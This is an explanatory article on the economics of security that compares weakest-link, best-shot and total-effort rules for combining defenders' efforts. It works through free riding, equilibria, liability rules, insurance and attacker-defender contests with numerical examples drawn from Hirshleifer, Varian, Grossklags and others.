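# Weakest-link, best-shot and total-effort models of security

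## What are the three rules for adding up security effort?

Weakest link, best shot and total effort are three rules for combining many separate efforts into one level of protection. Under the weakest-link rule, protection equals the smallest effort. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, and under the total-effort rule, it depends on the sum. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the three in a 1983 paper about goods that a whole community shares, such as flood defences. He called such rules "social composition functions"; a plainer name is "aggregation rules". In 2002, Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer systems, whose reliability and security depend on the work of many programmers and administrators.

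### Public goods and free riding

Protection that many people share is a public good. Ross Anderson, in the chapter *Economics* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, says a good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and there is no practical way to keep anyone from using it. Air defence meets both conditions. Anderson says that uncoordinated markets generally fail to supply such goods in the right amount.

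Suppose two shopkeepers on one street can each pay for an hour of a night watchman's time. An hour costs 30 and saves each shop 20 in expected losses, because the watchman walks past both doors. If both pay, each saves 40, spends 30 and ends up 10 ahead. If only one pays, she loses 10 and her neighbour gains 20 without paying. The neighbour is free riding, which means contributing less because someone else's effort protects him too.

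An hour costs each shopkeeper 30 and brings her 20, so she does better by not paying, whatever the other does, and neither pays. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. The street would be 20 better off if both paid. That is the social optimum, the set of choices that maximises total benefits minus total costs across all parties.

### The three rules

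The watchman's hours add up, but Hirshleifer argued that efforts often combine in other ways. He explained the weakest-link rule with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody. If the owners' efforts are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, protection is min(x₁, …, xₙ). In the blog post *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), the island has four owners, and Andy's high dyke doesn't protect him if Carl has built a low one. Kovenock and Roberson, economists who study conflicts over networks of targets, trace the term "weakest link" to these dykes.

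Hirshleifer's best-shot example was several defences against a single incoming missile. One hit saves everyone and near misses don't help, so protection depends only on the best effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ). The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, gives asteroid defence as a non-military example. Its example of total effort, x₁ + … + xₙ, is reducing greenhouse gases, where every country's cut helps but none is enough alone.

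Varian illustrated all three rules with city walls. The strength of a single wall may depend on the total labour of its builders. If the wall varies in height, the chance of holding the city may depend on the lowest point. If the city has several walls, that chance may depend only on the highest one.

Suppose three parties make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. The table shows their protection under each rule and how it changes when one of them adds a unit of effort.

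| Rule | Efforts 2, 5, 9 | First party goes from 2 to 3 | Second goes from 5 to 6 | Third goes from 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total effort | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The rule therefore determines whose extra effort raises protection. Under weakest link, only the first party can help, and 10 of the 16 units do nothing, since the other two parties could drop to 2 without reducing protection. If two parties tied for last place, neither could raise protection alone. Under best shot, only the third party's effort counts and the other 7 units are wasted. Someone who could place all 16 units, at the same cost per unit everywhere, would spread them evenly under weakest link, reaching 5.33, and give them all to one party under best shot, reaching 16. Sandler (2006), who applied Hirshleifer's idea to military alliances, counter-terrorism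 and weapons proliferation, concluded that a different rule can imply profoundly different policy.

### What settles the rule

The rule that applies depends on the layout of what is being protected and on what the attacker wants. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) works through the three rules for computer networks. A weak password on one machine can open a whole organisation, so the weakest-link rule applies. In peer-to-peer file sharing, many users' machines hold and send pieces of the same file. An attacker who wants to slow a transfer faces the combined effort of all the machines sending it, so total effort applies. A censor who wants to remove the file has to defeat every copy, so the best-shot rule applies and the best-protected copy determines whether the file survives.

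The weakest-link rule can fail even on Anarchia. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, considers a square island split equally between two owners, each with a coast as long as two sides of the square. The more nervous owner can also build along the boundary between the halves, paying for three sides instead of two, and then his neighbour's dyke no longer matters to him. If the neighbour wants protection as well, she can rely on that inner wall and build only her two sides of coast. Together they pay for five sides, where a common dyke would need four. The lowest dyke therefore determines everyone's protection only where nobody can wall himself off, or where doing so costs too much.

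Where the condition does hold, free riding works differently. Brooks borrows a two-player game from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Each player gains 2 if both contribute and nothing otherwise, and contributing costs 1. A player who holds back gets no free ride, because he goes unprotected along with the other. Both contributing is a Nash equilibrium that leaves each with 1. Neither contributing is one too, since a lone contributor would lose 1. (There is a third, in which each contributes with a probability of one half.)

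When dykes can be any height, there is a whole range of such equilibria. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) corrected Hirshleifer's original diagram for two people, A and B, which had failed to show that extra height on B's dyke is worth nothing to A as long as A's dyke is lower. In the corrected version, each person matches the other's dyke up to the greatest height they would ever be willing to build. If A's limit is 4 and B's is 6, the equilibrium Hirshleifer picked out is 4, the highest level at which the two still match. Any rise from 4 towards 6 helps B at A's expense. The efficient height lies somewhere in that range, so even the best equilibrium can fall short of the social optimum when the parties differ.

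### Between the three rules

Varian noted that many systems mix the cases. Hirshleifer's correction gives one way to model cases between weakest link and total effort, by ranking the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplying each by a weight, and adding the results. This gives the sum of the efforts if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest effort has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. Weights that decrease from one effort to the next give a result in between. For example, weights of 1, ½ and ¼ turn efforts of 2, 5 and 9 into 2 + 2.5 + 2.25 = 6.75.

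Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used a formula that covers the whole span from minimum to maximum. Economists call it the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because one number in it, ρ, fixes how easily one party's effort can stand in for another's:

G = (β₁x₁^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

G is the level of protection and the β's are positive weights. If every weight is 1/n, the formula is a generalised mean. At ρ = 1 it is the ordinary average, which is the total-effort rule on a smaller scale. As ρ falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the smallest effort, and as ρ rises towards plus infinity it approaches the largest. With the same three efforts:

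| ρ | Protection from 2, 5, 9 | Gain if the 2 becomes 3 | Gain if the 5 becomes 6 | Gain if the 9 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ (weakest link) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3.70 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1 (total effort, divided by 3) | 5.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6.06 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| towards +∞ (best shot) | 9.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Cases with ρ below 1 are called "weaker link". Everyone's effort counts, but an extra unit from the party doing the least adds the most. Cases with ρ above 1 are called "better shot", and an extra unit from the party doing the most adds the most. The results also depend on the weights. If every weight is 1 instead of 1/3, ρ = 1 gives the true sum of 16, but ρ = −1 gives 1.23, which is less than the weakest party's own effort.

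A rule very close to the minimum can still lead to different behaviour from the minimum itself. Cornes and Hartley proved this for identical people who split an income between private spending and the shared good. If each has an income of 12, and satisfaction is private spending multiplied by the level of protection, the best equilibrium under the exact weakest-link rule has everyone contribute 6. If ρ is very low but finite, there is only one equilibrium, and it approaches 4 each for two people and 2 each for five. When all n people contribute equally, a person who cuts his effort slightly lowers protection by the same amount under the exact minimum, but by only 1/n as much under the smooth formula, so he has more reason to contribute a little less.

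### Effort, protection and breach

Varian's notation separates effort, the level of protection and the probability of a breach, which discussions of security often confuse. Each party's effort is x, F(x₁, x₂) is the rule that combines the parties' efforts into a level of protection, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. A party that values a working system at v and pays c per unit of effort has an expected payoff of P(F)·v − c·x.

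Varian assumes that the probability of success, P, rises with protection, F, but by less and less. Suppose that P = F/(F + 4). Efforts of 2, 5 and 9 give a protection of 2 under weakest link and 16 under total effort. Protection is eight times as high under total effort, but the probability of failure falls only from 67% to 20%. Knowing that one system has "twice the protection" of another is therefore not enough to work out how much less often it fails.

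A party's expected loss also depends on how often attacks come. Grossklags and colleagues write it as p·L·(1 − s)·(1 − H), where p is the probability that an attack arrives, L is the loss if it succeeds, s is the share of the loss that the party has insured itself against, for instance with backups, and H is the joint protection level on a scale from 0 to 1. The breach probability, meaning the chance that an attack succeeds once it has arrived, is 1 − H. If the three efforts are put on the same scale as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with p = 0.4, L = 1,000 and no self-insurance (s = 0), the expected loss is 320 under weakest link, 187 under total effort (which they average over the parties) and 40 under best shot, although the efforts are the same in each case. Because defenders don't control p in this model, a year without breaches is poor evidence of good protection, since a network that nobody attacks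 suffers no breaches at any value of H.

### Many defenders, or the parts of one system

Hirshleifer and Varian described several defenders who each have their own costs and benefits and choose their own effort. The same arithmetic can describe the parts of a single system under one owner. Kovenock and Roberson treat all the targets that a terrorist group might strike as one weakest-link network from the government's point of view. They cite the IRA's statement, after it failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, that she would have to be lucky every time and the IRA only once. With a single owner there is no free riding, because the parts don't choose their own effort. The owner only has to decide where to put the effort, like the person with 16 units to place.

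One rule can also apply inside another within the same system. Suppose a house has two doors. The front door has two locks, of strength 2 and 9, and the back door has one lock of strength 5. If any burglar who can pick the harder lock can also pick the easier one, the front door is as strong as its better lock, which is 9. The house is as strong as its weaker door, so its protection is min(max(2, 9), 5) = 5. Replacing the lock of strength 2, the weakest in the house, with a better one would not make the house safer.

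## How much effort does each defender choose under each rule?

In Varian's model, each party chooses the effort x that maximizes its own expected payoff, P(F)·v − c·x. The same example can illustrate all three rules. Ada and Ben run a shared server, which is worth 10 to Ada and 20 to Ben when it works. Each unit of effort costs 1 to whoever makes it. The server works with probability P = 1 − e^(−F), where F is the level of protection, so it fails with probability e^(−F). With no protection it always fails, and each added unit of protection divides the chance of failure by about 2.7.

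Suppose Ada works alone, so that F is simply her own effort. Her payoff is 10(1 − e^(−x)) − x. A little more effort brings her 10e^(−x) per unit and costs her 1 per unit, so she stops where 10e^(−x) = 1, at x = ln 10, or about 2.30. The server then works with probability 0.90. Ben alone would stop where 20e^(−x) = 1, at ln 20, or about 3.00, and his server would work with probability 0.95. The results below build on these two "solo levels", which depend only on the ratio of each person's benefit to cost, v/c.

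### Total effort

Under total effort, Ada cares only about the sum of the two efforts. If Ben puts in 1, she adds 1.30 to reach her solo level of 2.30, and if he puts in 2.30 or more, she adds nothing. Ben does the same with his solo level of 3.00. A reaction function gives one party's best effort for every effort the other might make. Ada's is max(2.30 − x₂, 0) and Ben's is max(3.00 − x₁, 0), where x₁ is Ada's effort and x₂ is Ben's.

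Only one pair of efforts satisfies both formulas, so the only Nash equilibrium is for Ben to choose 3.00 and Ada 0. Ben always raises the sum to 3.00, where another unit of effort is worth 0.5 to Ada, half of what it costs her. The server works with probability 0.95, so Ada's payoff is 9.5 and Ben's is 19 − 3.00 = 16.0. Varian's general result is that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio makes all the effort and everyone else free rides, unless ratios tie.

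The social optimum counts both people's benefits, which add up to 30. Effort should continue until 30e^(−F) = 1, at F = ln 30 ≈ 3.40, where the server works with probability 0.967. Ben stops short of this because he ignores the 10 that Ada loses if the server fails. The loss is small in this example, since the two payoffs total 25.50 in equilibrium and 25.60 at the optimum.

The defender with the higher cost may also do all the work. If Ada's cost fell to 0.8 per unit, her benefit-cost ratio would be 12.5, still below Ben's 20, so Ben would go on supplying all 3.00 units at a cost of 1 each. At the optimum, Ada would instead supply 3.62 units at 0.8 each, and the server would work with probability 0.973.

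### Weakest link

Under the weakest-link rule, effort beyond the other person's level is wasted. Ada therefore matches Ben's effort up to her solo level, so her reaction function is min(x₂, 2.30). Ben's is min(x₁, 3.00). Any equal pair of efforts between 0 and 2.30 satisfies both, so there is a range of equilibria, as there was for Hirshleifer's dykes. If both do nothing, the server always fails and both payoffs are 0. If both choose 2.30, Ada's payoff is 6.70 and Ben's is 15.70.

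Varian takes the highest equilibrium in the range as the likely outcome, since both people prefer it to all the others. Whether real groups reach it is a question for experiments. Reliability is then 0.90, and it depends on Ada, who has the lower benefit-cost ratio. Ben would like more protection but can't get it by increasing his own effort.

At the social optimum both make the same effort, and each unit of protection costs 2 because both must supply it. The condition becomes 30e^(−x) = 2, which gives an effort of ln 15, or about 2.71, from each and a reliability of 0.933. Raising both efforts from 2.30 to this level would lower Ada's payoff by 0.07 and raise Ben's by 0.26. A payment from Ben to Ada of between 0.07 and 0.26 would leave both better off, but the model does not include such payments. Optimal reliability is also lower than under total effort, where it is 0.967. Varian shows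 that this holds in general, because a weakest-link system needs effort from everyone, while a total-effort system needs it only from the cheapest supplier.

### Best shot

Varian's 2002 text calls the best-shot case "equivalent" to total effort, with only the highest-ratio party contributing. This is right about the social optimum, where one person should supply all 3.40 units and the other none, because their efforts don't add up under best shot. It is also right that Ben choosing 3.00 and Ada choosing 0 is an equilibrium.

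Best shot also has a second equilibrium, with Ada at 2.30 and Ben at 0. If Ben does nothing, he gets 20 × 0.90 = 18. An effort of 0.70 from him would add nothing while Ada is at 2.30, and to raise protection to 3.00 he would have to supply all 3.00 units himself, for a payoff of 16.0. With Ben at 0, Ada does best at her solo level. Neither can gain by changing alone, and the server works with probability 0.90. Under total effort this pair would not last, because Ben would add 0.70 and raise reliability from 0.90 to 0.95, which is worth 1 to him.

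Under total effort, each person reduces effort smoothly as the other does more. Under best shot, Ben supplies 3.00 as long as Ada's effort is below about 1.61, and nothing above that. Ada supplies 2.30 until Ben's effort passes about 1.11. The second equilibrium, in which Ada supplies all the effort, disappears only if Ben values security so much more than Ada does that he would rather make his own full effort than rely on hers. With Ada's value at 10, Ben's would have to be about 49.

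| Rule | Equilibrium efforts (Ada, Ben) | Reliability in equilibrium | Efforts at the optimum | Reliability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0 and 3.00 | 0.95 | 3.40 in total | 0.967 |
| Weakest link | equal, anywhere from 0 to 2.30 | 0 to 0.90 | 2.71 each | 0.933 |
| Best shot | 0 and 3.00, or 2.30 and 0 | 0.95 or 0.90 | 3.40 from one person | 0.967 |

Best shot therefore combines free riding, as under total effort, with a coordination problem, as under weakest link. If two people each expect the other to do the work, a best-shot system can end up with no protection. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, because either person would then want to step in.

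### More defenders

Adding people tends to make a system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link. Varian considers people who value the system equally but have different costs of effort. The equilibrium depends on the person with the lowest cost under total effort and on the person with the highest cost under weakest link. A larger group is likely to include both someone with a very low cost and someone with a very high one.

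Suppose everyone values the system at 20 and each person's cost is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. The table gives the average reliability over many such groups, assuming the weakest-link groups reach their best equilibrium.

| Size of group | Total effort, equilibrium | Total effort, optimum | Weakest link, equilibrium | Weakest link, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.942 | 0.817 | 0.850 |
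| 10 | 0.932 | 0.993 | 0.768 | 0.850 |
| 100 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.752 | 0.850 |

The weakest-link optimum doesn't change with the size of the group because it depends on the average cost. The equilibrium gets worse as the group grows, since the person with the highest cost weighs only his own costs and benefits.

If everyone is instead identical, with a value of 10 and a cost of 1, the equilibrium sum of efforts under total effort stays at 2.30 however many people join, so reliability stays at 0.90. The optimal reliability rises with each new beneficiary, to 0.99 for ten people and 0.999 for a hundred, so with a hundred people the system fails a hundred times as often as it should. Under weakest link, each person at the best equilibrium weighs a benefit of 10 against a cost of 1. The group weighs 10n against n, which is the same ratio, so reliability is 0.90 at both the best equilibrium and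 the optimum for any number of people.

Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium falls short of the optimum because defenders differ. Identical defenders have no reason to free ride, and their only problem is agreeing on the best of their many equilibria.

### Fines and liability

A fine can make Ben take account of Ada's losses. Suppose he has to pay 10, the amount Ada loses, whenever the server fails under the total-effort rule. His payoff becomes

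20P − 10(1 − P) − x₂ = 30P − 10 − x₂.

He now stops where 30e^(−x) = 1, which is the social optimum of 3.40. Ada still does nothing, as she should. Varian's 2002 text prints the fine with a plus sign, as if the person at fault received money when the system failed, but the condition for the best effort that follows it is the correct one. His general rule is to fine the party with the lowest cost of effort, by an amount equal to everyone else's loss. (Ada and Ben have equal costs, so either would do.)

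Under strict liability, the payment goes to the victim, however careful the injurer was. Ada now has 10 if the server works and 10 in compensation if it fails, so her payoff is 10 − x₁ and she makes no effort. Under total effort this does no harm, because one person does all the work at the optimum. Varian calls the result delicate. If compensation exceeded the real loss, victims would prefer a failure, and he expects every failure to bring many plaintiffs, each seeking as much as they can get.

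Under weakest link, the same payment leads the server to fail every time. Ada makes no effort because she has 10 whether or not the server fails. Protection is the smaller of the two efforts, so it is 0 whatever Ben does, and Ben pays 10 each time. Making each liable for the other's loss doesn't solve the problem either. Each person's own loss is then covered, so each cares only about the compensation owed to the other. Ben would owe Ada 10, so he wants a protection level of only 2.30, and reliability in the best equilibrium is again 0.90.

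Varian's answer is a negligence rule. The court sets a standard of due care, and anyone who met it owes nothing. A person who fell short has to pay the other's loss if the system fails. Set the standard at the weakest-link optimum of 2.71 and suppose Ben meets it. If Ada makes a smaller effort x₁, her payoff is

10P − 20(1 − P) − x₁ = 30P − 20 − x₁.

When Ben meets the standard of 2.71, the payoff Ada gets while liable would rise with her effort up to 3.40, so she has a reason to raise it to 2.71. At 2.71 her liability ends and her payoff jumps from 5.29 to 6.63. Any effort beyond that is wasted because Ben's effort is then the smaller one. The same reasoning applies to Ben when Ada meets the standard, so both meeting it is an equilibrium.

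Varian adds in a footnote that many other equilibria remain and that the standard helps by drawing attention to the best one. In this example, the standard also eliminates every lower equilibrium. Suppose both defenders choose a lower level, such as 1. If Ada alone moves up to 2.71, she owes nothing, and Ben, who is still careless, has to cover her loss in any failure. Her payoff is then 10 − 2.71 = 7.29 for certain, while no shared level below the standard gives her more than 6.70.

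A negligence rule also works under total effort, but a court needs more information to apply it. Strict liability requires the court to know only the size of the loss and who could have prevented it most cheaply, whereas negligence requires it to know how much effort each party made and how much was right. *Scarcity of User Information and the Link Between Computer Security and Reliability* describes a case in which the right level of effort is especially hard to determine. The same programming errors cause ordinary crashes and security breaches, users find it too costly to tell the two apart, and the weakest link drives investment in security. The right standard of care then depends on the manufacturer's performance on both reliability and security, and a standard based on only one is no longer socially optimal.

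### Who moves first

So far Ada and Ben have chosen at the same time. If one moves first and the other can see that choice, the outcome may change. Under total effort, if Ada goes first, she does nothing, Ben supplies 3.00, and reliability is 0.95 as before.

If Ben goes first, his two sensible options are to supply 3.00 himself, for a payoff of 16.0, or to supply nothing, in which case Ada supplies her solo level of 2.30 and Ben gets 18. He supplies nothing, and reliability falls to 0.90. In the simultaneous game, Ada couldn't count on Ben to stay at zero, because he would gain by topping up her effort. Moving first lets him commit to supplying nothing. If his value were above about 49, he would still do the work himself. The threshold is the same under best shot, because in both cases he chooses between relying on Ada's effort and supplying all of it himself.

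Varian concludes that a total-effort system is never more reliable when people choose their effort in turn than when they choose at the same time, and it may be less reliable. If they do choose in turn, the person with the lower benefit-cost ratio should go first to make the system as reliable as possible.

Under weakest link, taking turns helps. If Ada goes first, she knows that Ben will match her up to 3.00, so she chooses 2.30, the level she likes best. If Ben goes first, he knows that Ada will match him only up to 2.30, so he chooses 2.30 too. Either way, only the best equilibrium remains, and reliability is 0.90. Hirshleifer used this to argue for expecting the best equilibrium in the first place. Reliability still falls short of the optimum of 0.933 because Ada has no reason to go above her solo level of 2.30 in either order.

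### Protecting or insuring

Ada and Ben could only protect the server or leave it. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), let each of N players buy self-insurance as well, which reduces only the buyer's own loss. A player's expected cost is the expected loss plus what the player spends on protection and insurance:

pL(1 − s)(1 − H) + b·e + c·s,

where e is the player's protection effort, from 0 to 1, and b and c are the prices of full protection and full insurance. As before, s is the insured share of the loss and H the joint protection level, so someone with no protection or insurance expects to lose pL. Costs and benefits both rise in straight lines here, without the diminishing returns in Varian's model, so under total effort players go all the way or do nothing.

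Suppose the expected loss with no protection is pL = 400, full protection costs b = 50 and full insurance costs c = 100. Under total effort, H is the average of everyone's effort, so a player who goes from no protection to full protection raises H by only 1/N. This saves him 400/N and costs him 50. With four players he saves 100, so protection is worthwhile, but with ten he saves only 40. In general, protection pays only if pL > bN, which here means fewer than eight players. If all ten players protected, each would pay 50 and lose nothing, but in equilibrium each insures for 100. If insurance cost more than 400, they would do nothing and each would expect to lose 400.

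In Varian's model, a larger group of identical people under total effort keeps the same level of protection. Each new member can contribute effort but adds nothing that needs protecting. In the averaged version, a new member also brings another machine to protect, so a given amount of effort is spread more thinly.

Even below the limit of eight, a group may fail to protect itself. Suppose there are four players and the other three all insure instead of protecting. A player who protects alone pays 50 and still expects to lose 300, for a total of 350. Insurance costs only 100, so everyone insuring is an equilibrium. Everyone protecting is also an equilibrium, and it costs each player 50. Grossklags and colleagues show that the outcome depends on where the group starts. Here, a player chooses protection only if the efforts of the other three add up to more than 2.5 out of a possible 3. Protection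 would be the sole equilibrium only if insurance cost more than 350.

Oddly, in a game with two players, making insurance more expensive for one can lead both to protect. Protecting alone costs 50 plus an expected loss of 200. If one player can't get insurance for less than 250, she protects whatever the other does. The other then protects too, because protection costs 50 and insurance costs 100.

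#### Weakest link in large groups

Under weakest link, if every player protects at level e, each expects to pay 400 − 350e, compared with 100 for insurance. Protection is worthwhile only if the shared level is above 6/7, or about 0.86. Below that, everyone insures. There are again many equilibria, but insurance removes most of the poor ones and gives each player a safe option that doesn't depend on anyone else.

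The option to insure matters more as the group grows. Suppose everyone plans to protect fully, but each player has a 1% chance of doing nothing. In a group of N, the chance that at least one player does nothing is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 10% for ten players, 63% for a hundred and almost 100% for a thousand. A player who protects pays 50 and loses 400 if anyone else does nothing. The average total is 99 in a group of 14, just below the insurance price of 100. In a group of 15 it is above 100, so every player who works this out insures instead. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that in a large group, a rumour that one player might drop out is enough to end protection.

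Protection is even harder to sustain when players differ. If one player can insure for 40, he will do that rather than pay 50 for protection, and everyone else's protection becomes useless. Grossklags and colleagues therefore expect protection equilibria to become rarer as groups grow, which is consistent with Varian's result for people with different costs.

#### The missing equilibrium under best shot

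Under best shot, one fully protected player is enough for everyone. Grossklags and colleagues report that identical players have no protection equilibrium. Everyone wants to protect when nobody does, but would rather leave it to someone else when everybody does, so players who all react at the same moment alternate between the two forever.

This is what happens when identical players all react in step, but an equilibrium still exists. If one player protects at a cost of 50 while the others do nothing, she has no reason to stop, because she would then lose 400 or pay 100 for insurance. The others pay nothing and lose nothing, so they have no reason to change either. This is a Nash equilibrium by the usual definition, and there is one for each player who might take the role, just as there were two for Ada and Ben. But nothing in the game determines who that player will be. In the longer draft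 of the same work, Grossklags and colleagues find this equilibrium for players who differ. It can arise when one of them has much more to lose than the others or can protect more cheaply. They also show that if players' starting efforts are random, the chance of reaching it falls towards zero as the group grows.

Identical players who can't agree on a protector might each protect at random, with a probability that makes protecting and waiting equally costly on average. In a group of ten with these prices, that probability is about 21%, and there is a 10% chance that nobody protects. Each player's expected cost is 50, so the group's is 500. A planner who could appoint one protector would spend 50 in total. Grossklags and colleagues say that, of the three classical rules, such guidance helps most under best shot, and they warn managers against requiring full protection from every employee in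 a best-shot system.

### The weakest target

Some attackers, such as a spammer who wants computers to send messages from, take whichever machines are easiest to capture. Grossklags and colleagues model this as a "weakest-target" game. In its simplest version, the attacker always succeeds against the player or players with the lowest protection and leaves everyone else unharmed. A careless neighbour therefore keeps you safe, whereas under the weakest-link rule he puts you in danger.

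The game has no equilibrium in which each player settles on one fixed level. With pL = 400 and b = 50, if everyone is at 0.30, they are all tied for lowest and the attacker hits them all. Any of them could go up to 0.31 for an extra 0.50 and save 400. The others do the same, and the level keeps rising until everyone is at 1. They are still tied there and the attacker gets in anyway, so each would rather drop to 0 and save the 50, and then the level starts rising again.

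An equilibrium exists if players choose at random, because then nobody can stay just ahead of the rest. Suppose full protection costs 200 and insurance still costs 100. Each player insures with probability 1 − (c/pL)^(1/(N−1)) and otherwise picks a protection level between 0 and c/b, which is 0.5. The probability of insuring is 75% with two players and 14% with ten, because a player in a larger group is less likely to have the lowest protection and is more willing to risk relying on protection instead of insurance.

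In this equilibrium, every choice that players make has the same expected cost, which is the price of insurance. Ten players therefore bear an expected cost of 1,000. About 771 of that is spent on protection and 143 on insurance, and the remaining 86 is the expected loss of players whom the attacker hits while they are uninsured. The spending on protection changes who the victim is but doesn't prevent any break-ins, because the attacker always succeeds against someone.

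A planner who wants the lowest total cost would leave one player unprotected as a decoy and buy that player full insurance for 100. The other nine need only a tiny amount of protection to stay above the decoy. The total cost falls from 1,000 to little more than 100, nearly all of it for insurance. If insurance cost more than the expected loss of 400, the planner would leave the decoy uninsured. Grossklags and colleagues find that in this game players put more effort into protection at equilibrium than at the social optimum for almost all prices, the reverse of what happens under total effort and best shot.

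Nobody would volunteer to be the decoy without being paid. Grossklags and colleagues suggest a honeypot, a computer that holds nothing of value and is set up to be broken into. It draws attackers away from real machines and lets its owner watch how they work. The argument for a decoy depends on the attacker taking the easiest target and stopping there. It would fail against an attacker who recognised the honeypot or went on to the next machine, and this model leaves out how attackers choose where to spend their effort.

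In a second version of the game, protection also lowers the attacker's chance of success against the weakest player, so a fully protected machine is safe even when it is tied for lowest. If protection costs no more than insurance, the only equilibrium in which each player has a fixed level is full protection by everyone. At the earlier prices of 50 for protection and 100 for insurance, ten players pay 500 in total and nobody gets hacked. A planner would still prefer the decoy, at about 100, and would choose full protection for all only when the group's total cost, N × b, is below the price of insuring one player. Grossklags and colleagues show that the equilibrium breaks down if even one player finds insurance cheaper than protection. He stops protecting, the others cut theirs to just above his level, and protection levels start rising again.

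## What changes when the attacker also chooses where to spend effort?

In the games so far, attacks came at a fixed rate, or the attacker always broke into the easiest machine. Varian ends his paper with a short model in which the attacker also chooses an effort. The defender makes effort x, the attacker makes effort y, and the system works with probability P(x − y), so each unit of the attacker's effort cancels one of the defender's. The defender's value v and unit cost c are as before, while the attacker gains w if the system fails and pays d per unit of effort. Each side has a maximum effort.

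Varian compares the two sides' ratios of cost to benefit, c/v and d/w. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make his maximum effort, and the attacker makes enough effort to keep him at that maximum.

Suppose Ben runs the server alone. It is worth 20 to him, effort costs him 1 per unit, and he starts at his solo level of 3.00. If he exerts effort x and the attacker exerts y, the server works with probability 1 − e^−(x−y), and it always fails if y reaches x. An attacker who gains 10 from a failure and also pays 1 per unit can match Ben at 3.00 and end up 7 ahead. Ben's best reply is to raise his effort to 6.00, restoring his lead. The attacker matches him again, and they continue until Ben reaches about 12. The attacker then gives up, because matching Ben would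 cost more than the 10 he stands to gain. If a failure were worth 40 to the attacker, Ben would give up first. Once the attacker reached 18, Ben would have to spend 21 to restore his lead, for an expected benefit of 19. The side whose effort costs more relative to what it stands to gain gives up first.

The race doesn't settle there. Once the attacker gives up, Ben has no reason to stay at 12, so he goes back to 3.00 and attacking is worthwhile again. Varian's equilibrium in which the defender is at his maximum has a similar problem. Because protection has diminishing returns in his model, attack has increasing returns, and cutting Ben's lead from 1 to 0 does far more damage than cutting it from 3 to 2. Varian's condition for the attacker's best effort therefore gives his worst one. If Ben's maximum is 5 and a failure is worth 40, the formula puts the attacker at 1.31, where he loses 0.31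 on average. He would gain 0.27 by doing nothing and 35 by matching Ben.

Ben can keep the attacker away with a fixed effort of 3.00 only if a failure is worth no more than about 3.15 times the attacker's cost per unit of effort. Under Varian's comparison of ratios, the limit would be 20 times. Above 3.15, and without limits on effort, the game has no equilibrium in fixed efforts, so both sides have to choose their efforts at random, as the players did in the weakest-target game.

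### Holding every front

Most systems can be attacked in more than one place. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) study a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. The defender has a weakest-link problem because losing any front loses him everything, while the attacker has a best-shot problem because successes after the first add nothing. Any contest that is weakest-link for one side is best-shot for the other, because if one side needs every component, the other needs just one.

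Clark and Konrad treat each front as a lottery. If the defender spends x on a front and the attacker spends y, the defender holds it with probability x/(x + y). Suppose winning is worth 100 to either side and effort costs the defender a quarter of what it costs the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender holds any single front with probability 0.8. The table shows how this advantage changes as fronts are added.

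| Fronts | Chance of holding all | Defender's spending | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 16.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 25.6 | 38.4 |
| 3 | 51% | 30.7 | 20.5 |
| 4 | 41% | 32.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 32.8 | 0 |

With more than five fronts, a defender who always fought would have a negative expected payoff, so he sometimes makes no effort. He can't do this every time, because the attacker would then need only a token effort, which a small defensive effort would beat. Clark and Konrad's general result is that the defender's payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, even if he has an advantage on each one.

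Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, remove luck from the individual fights by assuming that whoever puts more force on a target wins it, with ties going to the defender. Suppose a network of five targets is worth 1,000 to the defender, breaking into it is worth 100 to the attacker, and each unit of force costs either side 1. In one equilibrium, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 100 and puts that much force on every target. The attacker stays away half the time. Otherwise he picks one target at random and hits it with a random force between 0 and 100. Overall, he breaks in a quarter of the time. On average, the defender spends 250 and ends up 500 ahead, while the attacker breaks even.

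The attacker has no reason to hit two targets. The defender guards every target with the same force, so the weaker of two attacks could succeed only if the stronger one also succeeded. The defender has no reason to favour one target, because the attacker is equally likely to choose any of them. The game has other equilibria, including one in which the defender draws a separate random amount for each target. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one target in a weakest-link network, a strategy they call guerrilla warfare.

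Clark and Konrad's attacker, in contrast, attacks every front. In a lottery, the first unit of effort on a front raises the chance of winning more than the next unit does, so the attacker does better by spreading effort. But Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, found that attackers in the laboratory often struck a single target under the lottery rule too.

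Kovenock and Roberson measure the defender's relative strength by dividing the value he puts on the network by the attacker's value times the number of targets. In the example this is 1,000/(100 × 5) = 2. With ten targets the ratio is 1, and the defender's expected payoff is zero. With twenty it is 0.5, the defender leaves the whole network unprotected half the time, and the attacker expects to gain 50.

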